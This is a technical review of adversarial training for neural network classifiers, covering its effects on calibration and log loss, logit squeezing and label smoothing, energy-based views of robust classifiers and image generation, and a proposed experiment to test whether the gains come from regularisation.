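You might expect a robust classifier to separate the right class from the others by a wide margin of logits. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019), the margins of adversarially trained networks were narrower than those of ordinary ones. If the logits are roughly linear near an input, the smallest maximum-norm change that moves it from the right class y to another class j is

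$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

Adversarial training shrinks the logit gap, but it shrinks the gradient gap much more. For example, dividing a logit gap of 10 by a gradient gap of 500 gives 0.02 as the smallest change that flips the prediction. If adversarial training reduces the gaps to 4 and 40, the smallest change rises to 0.1, while the confidence of a two-class model falls from 99.995% to 98.2%. The formula predicted 55.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a one-step attack, and the measured accuracy was about 56%.

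Shafahi and colleagues attribute the narrower margins to the cross-entropy loss. A network makes more mistakes on attacked inputs, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so training favours lower confidence.

The largest comparison, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022), matched 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The robust networks consistently had lower average confidence when they were wrong, but they were not always better calibrated on clean data. Some of them had also trained on extra data, so adversarial training may not explain all of the differences.

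Grabinski and colleagues report average calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the robust ones. These can't be standard expected calibration errors (ECEs), since an overconfident network with 95% accuracy can have an ECE of at most 0.05. The paper's definition covers a family of measures, some of which give more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so the figures are better for ranking the networks than for estimating a gain in log loss.

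*Soften to Defend* (2024) reports that adversarial training reduced overconfidence on clean images and gave better calibration than ordinary training. But adversarial training can also lower confidence too much. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021), a robust CIFAR-10 classifier was underconfident on clean images. Training on attacked inputs creates this risk because the confidence that suits them is too low for clean inputs, which are easier to classify. If the robust model in the table were only 70% confident, its log loss would be 0.46, almost as high as the overconfident model's.

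Adversarial training doesn't always lower confidence. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a text classifier trained with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method, had an average confidence of 99.97% on clean text, compared with 97.08% for the baseline. The paper also describes a two-class model whose confidence was deliberately lowered to 50.00007%. The model was still about 89% accurate, but probabilities this close to 50% give a log loss of 0.69, the same as assigning each class 50%.

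There is less evidence that adversarial training improves refinement. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. On clean ImageNet images, the ordinary network's confidence separated them best. Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on clean images, so their refinement term is probably worse.

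### Cheaper ways to improve calibration

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, compared several remedies for overconfidence on the same wide ResNet design. One was confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains on adversarial examples but lowers the confidence of their labels. Another was label smoothing, which moves some of the probability in each training label from the right class to the others. The table gives the ECE on clean test images in percentage points:

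| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| CCAT | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.64 | 2.27 |

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) left calibration almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and worsened it on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling and label smoothing both gave much better calibration without adversarial examples. The result may not hold for standard adversarial training, which, unlike CCAT, keeps the original labels.

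The last method in the table is the researchers' own. They had ranked test images by how small a change could fool an ordinary network, and found that the network was most overconfident on the easily fooled images. On ImageNet, however, its predictions for the most easily fooled images were fairly well calibrated. Their method therefore softens the labels of easily fooled training images more than those of other images. It uses attacks only to rank the images and trains the network on clean ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 79.2%.

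### Log loss in deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) reports direct measurements of log loss. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The paper also tests mixed training, which gives equal weight to clean examples and FGSM examples. The FGSM radius is 1% of each input's range, about a third of the usual radius on CIFAR-10.

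On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy, log loss and the Brier score, which is based on squared errors in the probabilities. These gains appeared at every ensemble size tested, and adversarial training beat random changes to the inputs of the same size. Temperature scaling could not have produced the whole gain, because it doesn't change accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Averaging several networks also reduces estimation error, so a larger ensemble leaves less of it for adversarial training to remove.

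The researchers also tested networks that predict a number by giving the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The table shows the average test NLL for seven of their regression datasets, where lower is better:

| Dataset | One network | One network, adversarial training | Five networks, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.55 | 2.57 | 2.41 |
| Concrete | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.06 |
| Energy | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
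| Kin8nm | −1.11 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.65 | −4.08 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 2.87 | 2.91 | 2.83 |

Adversarial training didn't help significantly on any of the seven datasets. Even the gain of 0.10 on Energy is small compared with the reported variation of 0.28 to 0.40. An ordinary ensemble of five did better than adversarial training on all seven.

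On the naval data, adversarial training raised the NLL by 1.57 nats. If both networks were well calibrated, adversarial training made the predicted distributions nearly five times as wide. The ordinary network predicted this dataset almost perfectly, so adversarial training had little estimation error to remove. The ordinary network's distributions were also very narrow, and adversarial training may have widened them because even a 1% change to the inputs moved the predictions by much more than their usual error.

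### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) aims directly at smooth probabilities. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, add this penalty to the ordinary NLL:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x+r)\big)$$

The attacker looks for the small change r that most alters the predicted distribution, regardless of the true label. Suppose a two-class model gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.7 on the altered one, which makes the penalty 0.12. If the altered input also got 0.9, the penalty would be zero, but the loss in ordinary adversarial training would still be 0.11, so training would keep raising the probability towards 1.

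FGSM can't find r, because the divergence is lowest at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. VAT works around this in four steps:

1. Take a tiny step from x in a random direction.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence there. This is one step of the power method, so it points roughly in the most sensitive direction.
3. Rescale the gradient to length ε, and use it as r.
4. Update the network to lower the clean NLL plus the penalty.

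The whole procedure takes at most about three times as much computation as ordinary training. More steps of the power method did not substantially improve the results.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the virtual adversarial training (VAT) penalty is ε²‖β‖²/(2σ²). *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), which introduced VAT, notes the similarity to ridge regression. For logistic regression with a small radius ε, the penalty is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖², where p is the predicted probability. This is largest when p is ½ and almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1, even if the prediction is wrong. Adversarial training raises the loss most on confident mistakes, so it regularises quite different examples from VAT.

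VAT clearly lowered test error. The first column below is for a fully connected network on MNIST and the second for a convolutional network with dropout on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.11 | 6.67 |
| Random changes | 0.84 | 6.30 |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 0.79 | – |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 0.71 | – |
| VAT | 0.64 | 5.81 |

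Random changes achieved more than half of VAT's improvement on MNIST and less than half on CIFAR-10. VAT can also use unlabelled images, since the penalty needs no label. When only 4,000 of the CIFAR-10 images were labelled, a smaller network had an error of 14.9% with VAT and 18.6% with random changes.

These are error rates, so we can't tell how much log loss improved. With a larger network, Miyato and colleagues also added a term that rewards confident predictions, and error with 4,000 labels fell from 14.2% to 13.2%. However, such a term can easily make a network overconfident.

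### Copying the effect without adversarial examples

If robust networks have small logits, making the logits small might make a network robust. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tried this in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* with logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. Their main method, adversarial logit pairing, penalizes the squared distance between an image's logits before and after an attack. They reported that this method raised ImageNet accuracy under attack to 27.9%, from 3.9% with mixed training.

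Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, argued that logit pairing works largely by shrinking the logits. Logit pairing penalises the distance between two sets of logits, and a network can reduce that distance by scaling all its logits down. On CIFAR-10, logit pairing lowered the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half the improvement that logit pairing did against a ten-step attack. Adding logit squeezing to logit pairing lowered accuracy under attack.

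*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) points out that label smoothing also shrinks logits. When Summers and Dinneen used labels that gave the right class only 25% of the probability, the range of the logits fell from about 20 to 1.2. Their network, trained only on clean images, was still more than 40% accurate under the ten-step attack.

Shafahi and colleagues found that label smoothing alone slightly reduced robustness on MNIST, but that label smoothing or logit squeezing worked well when combined with Gaussian noise on the training images. On CIFAR-10, one network trained with logit squeezing had 90.5% accuracy on clean images and 52.3% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for an adversarially trained network.

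Smoothing this strong can make the log loss much worse. In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, the training labels gave the right class a probability of 14.5% and each of the nine wrong classes 9.5%. The network trained on these labels was 92.9% accurate on clean images. If it gave its predicted class 14.5% and every other class 9.5%, its log loss on those images would be about 1.96 nats, not far below the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Temperature scaling with a temperature below 1 could probably undo most of this increase.

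### Stronger attacks and the robustness claims

Most of the robustness claimed for small logits disappeared under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet network with up to 1,000 steps, while Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with the 27.9% that Kannan and colleagues had reported. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their figures came from different, unreleased networks.

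Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with each method and searched for the most damaging attack settings. The table gives accuracy under a default PGD attack and under their strongest one, which used larger steps, more of them and many random restarts:

| Dataset | Training method | Default attack (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
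|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial examples only | 95.2 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial examples only | 16.0 | 6.7 |

The CIFAR-10 attacks used a radius of 16/255, twice the usual one, so even adversarial training did badly. Logit squeezing had made the loss surface around each image bumpy, so attacks that follow gradients often got stuck. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reviews similar evidence, but adds that logit squeezing can slightly improve robustness to attacks that don't use gradients.

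Label smoothing did no better. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points defeated it, and concluded that it gives no real or stable robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues tested one of their own squeezed CIFAR-10 networks with a 1,000-step attack, its accuracy fell from 52.3% to 40.9%. They acknowledged that this made it less robust than the adversarially trained network.

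A network can therefore be as unconfident as a robust network without being robust. When adversarial training improves log loss on clean inputs, the improvement may have little to do with the network's resistance to attack.

Adversarial logit pairing kept a small advantage in some settings. Adding it to mixed training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.8% to 70.4%. When Mosbach and colleagues added it to training on adversarial examples only, accuracy under attack fell slightly on both datasets. They could not say whether the gains with mixed training reflected real robustness or only a loss surface that was harder to search.

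## Do adversarially trained classifiers also learn which inputs are likely?

Adversarially trained classifiers learn something about what real images look like, since a simple search can use one to turn noise into a recognisable picture. But there is no good evidence that they learn how likely each input is. Any classifier's outputs define a density over inputs, but the adversarial loss doesn't depend on that density, and computing exact likelihoods from it is impractical for images.

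### A density hidden in the logits

A classifier gives an input x one logit f_y(x) for each class y. The softmax function uses only the differences between logits, so their overall level has no effect on the predicted probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use that spare level to define a density. They treat exp f_y(x) as the unnormalised joint probability of x and y, and sum over the classes:

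$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_y\exp f_y(x)$$

E(x) is the energy of the input, and lower energy means higher density. Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. A classifier trained using this interpretation is called a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 97.6% and the input an energy of −5.02. Adding 3 to each logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −8.02, which makes the input 20 times as likely relative to other inputs.

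The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an input is E(x) + log Z, where E(x) is the input's energy and Z is the normalizing constant. If a network adds 10 to its logits for every input, the energy of each test image falls by 10 and log Z rises by 10, so the NLL stays the same. We therefore can't tell which of two networks fits better by comparing their average energies on test images. With two input features, a computer could approximate Z by summing over a fine grid, but this is infeasible for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. Researchers have nevertheless developed and tested joint energy-based models (JEMs) almost exclusively on images, as *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out.

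### Training the energy directly

Maximum likelihood is possible without Z, because its gradient needs only samples from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p(x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta E(x')\big]-\nabla_\theta E(x)$$

Each update lowers the energy of a real image x and raises the energy of the model's own samples x′. Grathwohl and colleagues drew the samples by Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little noise. They took 20 steps per update, usually continuing from saved samples. They then added the resulting gradient to the gradient of the ordinary classification loss.

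Their CIFAR-10 model reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary wide ResNet. Most of that difference probably comes from removing batch normalisation, which alone raised an ordinary network's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Training regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. The learned density was also only a rough guide to which inputs were likely. It was higher for a CIFAR-10 image than for a photograph of a house number 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

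### The gradient of adversarial training

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, of adversarial training, compare this gradient with the adversarial one. Let (x, y) be a real example and (x̂, ŷ) a sample from the model. The gradient of the joint log-likelihood is the average of ∇f_y(x) − ∇f_ŷ(x̂), where ∇ is taken with respect to the parameters. Adding and subtracting ∇f_y(x̂) splits it in two:

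$$\underbrace{\nabla f_y(x)-\nabla f_y(\hat x)}_{\text{consistency}}\;+\;\underbrace{\nabla f_y(\hat x)-\nabla f_{\hat y}(\hat x)}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

The contrastive part equals ∇ log p(y|x̂) when averaged over the labels ŷ that the model predicts for x̂. If x̂ is an adversarial example instead of a model sample, this gradient is the update that adversarial training makes. Ordinary training corresponds to setting x̂ = x, which removes the consistency part.

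The two ways of finding x̂ are also similar. An untargeted PGD attack raises the cross-entropy, which equals −f_y(x) − E(x). Leaving out step sizes and projections, the directions of movement are:

$$\text{PGD: }-\nabla_xE(x)-\nabla_xf_y(x)\qquad\text{Langevin: }-\nabla_xE(x)+\text{noise}$$

PGD and Langevin dynamics both move inputs towards lower energy. PGD also moves them away from the true class, while Langevin dynamics adds noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a biased form of maximum likelihood, and that this explains why robust classifiers can generate images.

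### Where the resemblance ends

Langevin dynamics can start from noise, so it can reach regions far from the data where the model wrongly puts density. An adversarial example stays within the perturbation radius of a real image, so training on it gives no direct information about the energy of a blank image or random noise, although the regions around such inputs could contain nearly all of the probability.

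The missing consistency part matters even more, because the adversarial loss depends only on the class probabilities at the attacked inputs. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits therefore never changes the loss, even if the number differs between inputs. We could take any robust classifier and replace each logit f_y(x) with log p(y|x). The new classifier would have the same class probabilities, accuracy and robustness, but the exponentials of its logits would sum to 1 for every input, so its energy would be zero everywhere and its density uniform.

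TRADES penalises differences between the predicted probabilities for clean and attacked images. According to Wang and colleagues, this partly makes up for the missing term. But equal probabilities don't guarantee equal logits, so the penalty doesn't determine the density either.

Whatever the energy of a robust classifier captures must therefore come from the network's design and how it trains. One likely influence is that the cross-entropy gradients with respect to an example's logits always sum to zero. As a result, training a standard final layer leaves the average of the class weights unchanged, apart from weight decay, and the average logit tends to stay small. Low energy then mostly means that one logit is far above the rest, so much of what looks like density may be confidence. With ten classes, an average logit of zero and the other nine logits equal, a top logit of 9 gives an energy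 of about −9.0 and a confidence of 99.96%, while a top logit of 4.5 gives −4.6 and 94%.

### Attacks can raise the density

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, found that untargeted attacks produced images with lower energy than the originals. If energy measured how natural an image looks, we would expect these attacks to raise it instead. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, did raise the energy. This agrees with the formulas, since a targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of its target, which reverses the push towards lower energy.

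Suppose an untargeted attack changes the logits in the earlier example from 5, 1 and 0 to 4, 7 and 0. The classifier now picks the wrong class, and the energy falls from −5.02 to −7.05, which makes the attacked image 7.6 times as likely as the original. But the joint energy of the image and its true label, −f_y(x), rises from −5 to −4. Papers that describe adversarial examples as high-energy often refer to this joint energy, so they don't necessarily contradict Mirza and colleagues.

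Mirza and colleagues also divide adversarial training into three phases. Robust overfitting occurs in the third, when the energies of clean and attacked images diverge sharply. The energy gap is therefore a possible warning sign of overfitting, but it doesn't show how likely either image is.

### Stronger defences give flatter surroundings

Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscapes*, avoided needing to know Z by comparing each image only with its neighbours under the same network. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a small random change to a test image sharply lowered its log-density. After adversarial training, neighbouring images had nearly the same density as the original. The log-density around each image became flatter as the training radius rose from 2/255 to 6/255.

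Their flatness measure Φ uses the slope of the log-density, which doesn't involve Z:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)=\sum_yp(y\mid x)\,\nabla_xf_y(x)$$

They compute the length of this gradient at points around each test image, along random pairs of directions. They then sum the lengths, average over directions and images, and negate the result. Values closer to zero mean a flatter landscape.

They compared adversarial training with Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, and with AMSReg, their own penalty on an upper bound for the squared slope of the log-density. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under a five-step attack at a radius of 8/255:

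| Network | Defence | Φ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDNet | None | −13,036 | 91.5 | 1.7 |
| DDNet | Adversarial training | −2,066 | 85.9 | 45.7 |
| DDNet | Jacobian regularisation | −1,693 | 86.1 | 18.3 |
| DDNet | AMSReg | −769 | 85.5 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-18 | None | −13,974 | 94.7 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | −1,055 | 85.3 | 57.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Jacobian regularisation | −1,945 | 82.3 | 14.7 |
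| ResNet-18 | AMSReg | −660 | 86.9 | 11.1 |

Stronger defence went with a flatter landscape within one method, but not across methods. AMSReg gave the flattest landscape on both networks but much less robustness than adversarial training, and the same happened on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Lin and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that this is because Φ measures slopes around random changes, whereas adversarial training flattens the landscape most in the directions that attacks use.

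Φ also depends on the scale of the logits. When one class dominates, halving every logit roughly halves the slope but leaves the predicted labels unchanged. Adversarially trained networks tend to have smaller logits, so part of their flatness may come from lower confidence.

### A flat density can fit badly

A uniform density has zero slope everywhere, so it has the best possible Φ, but it fits clean CIFAR-10 images far worse than an ordinary flow model. A density that fits photographs well should be lower for noisy photographs than for clean ones, because noisy photographs are rarer.

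Flattening a model's density improves its fit only if the density was too narrow. Doubling the variance of a single Gaussian always halves the average slope of its log-density at the data. The doubling improves the held-out NLL if the model started with half the true variance and worsens it if the model started at the true variance, so we need to know the starting error to tell whether flattening improved the fit.

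Lin and colleagues also plotted the log-densities of clean test images and randomly perturbed ones. Adversarial training brought the two distributions closer together and tended to lower the log-densities of clean images relative to those of perturbed ones. This could mean that the network fits clean data worse, or that training corrected a density that was too narrow. We can't tell which from the plots, because the unknown normalizing constant Z shifts each network's plot by a different amount.

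### Generating images with a robust classifier

A researcher can generate an image of a cat by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the classifier's probability for "cat". This usually produces meaningless patterns with an ordinary classifier, but something like a cat with an adversarially trained one. Researchers mostly judge such images by two scores. The inception score is high when a standard network assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better.

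Wang and colleagues used their theory to improve this procedure. Raising the probability of a class also pushes towards higher energy, so they removed that push in one version and reversed it in another. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the inception score rose from 9.26 to 9.77 and 9.80, respectively, while FID barely changed, from 56.72 to 56.26 and 55.91. For comparison, they list a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, with an inception score of 9.46 and an FID of 3.17. They attribute the mismatch between inception score and FID to images with realistic overall structure but flawed local detail.

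The quality of generated images also depends on the starting images. Wang and colleagues began from Gaussian noise with the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10 test images, so some information about the data came from outside the classifier. Mirza and colleagues propose WEAT, which weights training examples by their energy, and generate images from the resulting classifier without any generative training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Classifier Can Do More* that WEAT reached an FID of 30.74 with starting images based on principal components, the main directions of variation in the data. With another kind of starting image that also used information about the data, the FID was 177.92. The classifier's density was the same in both cases, so FID can't depend on that density alone.

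In their follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), Mirza and colleagues report that robust classifiers also struggle to produce images that are both good and varied. A density that fits the data has to cover unusual images as well as typical ones.

Comparing the energies of generated and real images is a more direct check. If a density fits well, its samples should have about the same range of energies as real data. Jiang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 using the joint energy. For adversarially trained classifiers, the energies of clean and attacked images overlapped almost completely, but those of clean and generated images overlapped much less than they did for JEMs. This suggests that adversarial training alone leaves the density poorly fitted, although imperfect sampling could cause some of the mismatch.

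### Training for accuracy, robustness and generation

An early attempt to combine adversarial training with joint energy-based models (JEMs) added it to the classification loss. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) reports that this made training more stable and improved the samples. More recent methods also change how the model learns its energy function.

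Jiang and colleagues' method, EB-JDAT, still uses Langevin samples to learn the clean density. It also searches for nearby images with high energy and trains the network to lower their energy to that of the clean images. In an ablation, the robust classification loss alone gave 88.95% clean accuracy and an FID of 173.53. Adding the term for attacked images improved these to 89.84% and 42.57, and adding the clean density term improved them further to 90.37% and 39.67. A regulariser would produce such a gain in clean accuracy, but the run with only the classification loss collapsed at epoch 41, so unstable training may explain part of the gain.

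Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, abandon Langevin dynamics. Their method, dual adversarial training (DAT), starts from a robust classifier and repeats three steps:

1. Take images from an unrelated collection and change them over T gradient steps to lower their energy.
2. Train the network to tell the results from real training images, using 1/(1 + exp(E(x))) as the probability that an image is real.
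3. Train it on ordinary adversarial examples to keep the classification robust.

The second step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the altered ones. Standard adversarial training does not make this comparison. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results. The Euclidean attacks have a radius of 0.5 and the maximum-norm attacks have a radius of 8/255, so robust accuracy can be compared only between results for the same type of attack.

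| Method | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | Euclidean | 92.9 | 40.5 | 38.4 |
| Adversarial training | Euclidean | 92.43 | 75.73 | 28.41 |
| DAT, T = 40 | Euclidean | 91.92 | 75.75 | 9.12 |
| DAT, T = 50 | Euclidean | 90.72 | 74.65 | 7.57 |
| JEM | Maximum norm | 92.90 | 4.28 | 38.40 |
| WEAT | Maximum norm | 83.36 | 49.02 | 30.74 |
| EB-JDAT | Maximum norm | 90.39 | 66.30 | 27.42 |

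With 40 steps, DAT cut the FID by two thirds compared with adversarial training and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. Ten more steps improved the images further but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.2 points. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, DAT with a large modern network reached an FID of 3.29, about the same as a specialised image generator. Its clean accuracy was 75.78%, down from 78.25% before the generative training. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) has since trained an energy-based generator at the same resolution by contrasting real images with negative samples.

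### Good samples from a density that ignores frequency

DAT also provides the clearest reason not to infer a good density from good samples. Its energy training builds on *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022), which showed that this kind of training learns which inputs can occur (the support of the data) but not how often each occurs. Yin and colleagues extend the result to classifiers. They prove that, given unlimited data, a flexible enough network, and attacks that always reach the lowest energy, every possible real image ends up with an energy of exactly zero, so common and rare images have the same density.

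Suppose real images come from two regions of equal size, with 90% from the first and 10% from the second. A uniform density over both regions gives each half the probability. Its expected negative log-likelihood is 0.37 nats higher than that of the true density, although every sample from it is a realistic image.

Practical training takes a limited number of steps, and Yin and colleagues think the search may then capture some of the variation in how often different images occur, which the ideal energy does not capture. If so, how often different images are generated depends on the search and its starting images as well as on the energy. FID measures the combined effect, whereas the likelihood of clean data depends only on the energy.

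## How can an experiment show that the effect is regularisation?

To tell whether adversarial training acted as a regulariser, researchers need to measure the clean loss on both training and held-out data, and how the improvement on held-out data changes with the size of the training set and the perturbation radius ε. A lower clean loss on held-out data isn't enough, because longer training, lower confidence or a badly tuned baseline can produce the same result.

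### Splitting the change in held-out loss

Because held-out loss is the sum of the training loss and the generalisation gap, any change in it has the same two parts. If Δ stands for the adversarially trained model's figure minus the ordinary model's, then

$$\Delta\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{held-out}}=\Delta\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{train}}+\Delta\,\text{gap}$$

Suppose an ordinary network has a clean NLL of 0.10 on its training data and 0.40 on held-out data, and an adversarially trained one has 0.16 and 0.35. As we would expect from regularisation, the training loss rises by 0.06, but the gap between training and held-out loss narrows by 0.11, so the held-out loss falls by 0.05. If the adversarially trained network instead had 0.04 and 0.35, the held-out loss would fall by the same amount, but all of that improvement would come from a better fit to the training data.

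Both training losses have to be measured on unaltered training examples, with dropout and augmentation switched off. During adversarial training, the software usually reports the loss on attacked examples, which is higher than the loss on unaltered ones.

The gap between the ordinary model's training and test scores also limits how much a regulariser can improve the test score. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a small version of the flow model GLOW on CIFAR-10. It scored 3.386 bits per dimension on the training images and 3.464 on the test images, a gap of 0.078. A defence that leaves the training fit unchanged or worse could improve the test score by about 0.078 at most, by closing the gap completely. For comparison, mixed training worsened the clean score of Pope and colleagues' GLOW by 0.2.

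A narrower gap between training and test error is weak evidence of regularisation on its own, since a model that guesses uniformly has no gap at all. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) also points out that modern networks can fit their training data almost perfectly, which makes the gap almost equal to the test error. Any method that lowers the test error of such a network therefore narrows the gap by about the same amount, whether or not it works by regularisation.

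### What regularisation predicts

If regularisation causes the gain, the clean training loss should normally rise, and the gap between clean training and test loss should narrow by more than that rise. Wang and colleagues' language model showed this pattern on WikiText-2. However, adversarial training with a small perturbation radius can regularise a linear regression with more weights than examples without raising its training error.

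The gain should also depend on n, the number of training examples, and on ε. For a smooth model with few parameters and a large sample, a small radius changes the expected held-out NLL by roughly

$$-\frac{a\,\varepsilon}{n}+b\,\varepsilon^2$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the data. The first term is the reduction in estimation error, if a is positive, and the second is the added bias. The best radius is then a/(2bn), and any radius more than twice as large does harm. With ten times as much data, the best radius is ten times smaller and the gain is a hundred times smaller. A neural network may well follow different powers of n, but we would still expect the best radius to lie above zero and the gain to shrink as the data grow.

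Other causes leave different traces:

| Cause of the gain | Clean training loss | What should remove the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | Usually higher | A much larger training set |
| Easier optimisation | Lower | A better optimiser or learning rate for the ordinary model |
| Extra computation | Usually lower | As many passes through the network for the ordinary model |
| Data augmentation | Usually higher | Random noise of a well-chosen size for the ordinary model |
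| Better calibration | Usually higher | Temperature scaling for both models |
| Poorly tuned baseline | Usually higher | Tuned weight decay and early stopping for the ordinary model |

A gain on clean data that can be explained by augmentation, calibration or a poorly tuned baseline may still come from regularisation. If the gain disappears when the baseline is trained with random noise or weight decay, adversarial training may still have reduced overfitting, but a method that needs less compute would have done as well.

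### Training on fresh data at every step

Nakkiran and colleagues separate faster optimisation from the effects of a finite sample by training the same network twice for the same number of steps, once on a fixed training set that is reused and once on new examples at every step. CIFAR-10 is too small for this, so they made a synthetic version of about 6 million images with an image generator and labelled them with an accurate classifier. They then trained one copy of the network for 100 passes over 50,000 images and the other for one pass over 5 million.

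The same design would work for adversarial training, with four runs instead of two. If adversarial training lowers the clean loss even when every example is new, it is probably helping the optimiser, because there is little overfitting to reduce. If it lowers the loss when examples are repeated but raises it when every example is new, regularisation is the better explanation.

The choice of measure matters. Nakkiran and colleagues mostly compared soft error, which is one minus the probability given to the right label. It was nearly the same in both runs for many networks, and often within 3 percentage points across 500 randomly chosen designs. But the test log loss diverged drastically. When a network is trained on the same examples until it fits them, its weights keep growing and its predictions become ever more confident. A regulariser may therefore have much more room to improve log loss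 than soft error, but temperature scaling could also remove part of the excess log loss.

### A concrete experiment

CIFAR-10 and a small network would be enough for a useful test:

1. Set aside 5,000 training images for validation, and draw nested training sets of 500, 5,000 and 45,000 images from the rest.
2. Train adversarially at radii of 0 (ordinary training), 1/16, 1/4, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixel levels out of 255.
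3. Train further networks on random noise that moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount. Include the same sizes as the attack and some larger ones.
4. Tune the learning rate, weight decay and stopping time separately for each method, with the same number of trials.
5. Choose all settings by clean validation NLL, then measure clean training and test NLL, before and after temperature scaling.
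6. Attack the chosen networks with many-step PGD, using several step sizes and random restarts, and with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

The experiment needs very small radii because adversarial training may start to hurt clean accuracy well below the radii that defenders use. A sweep that starts at 2/255 could miss a gain. Training with random noise of the same size as the attack tests whether the direction of the change matters. But random noise regularises less at equal size, so it is fairer to compare noise and attack each at the size that works best.

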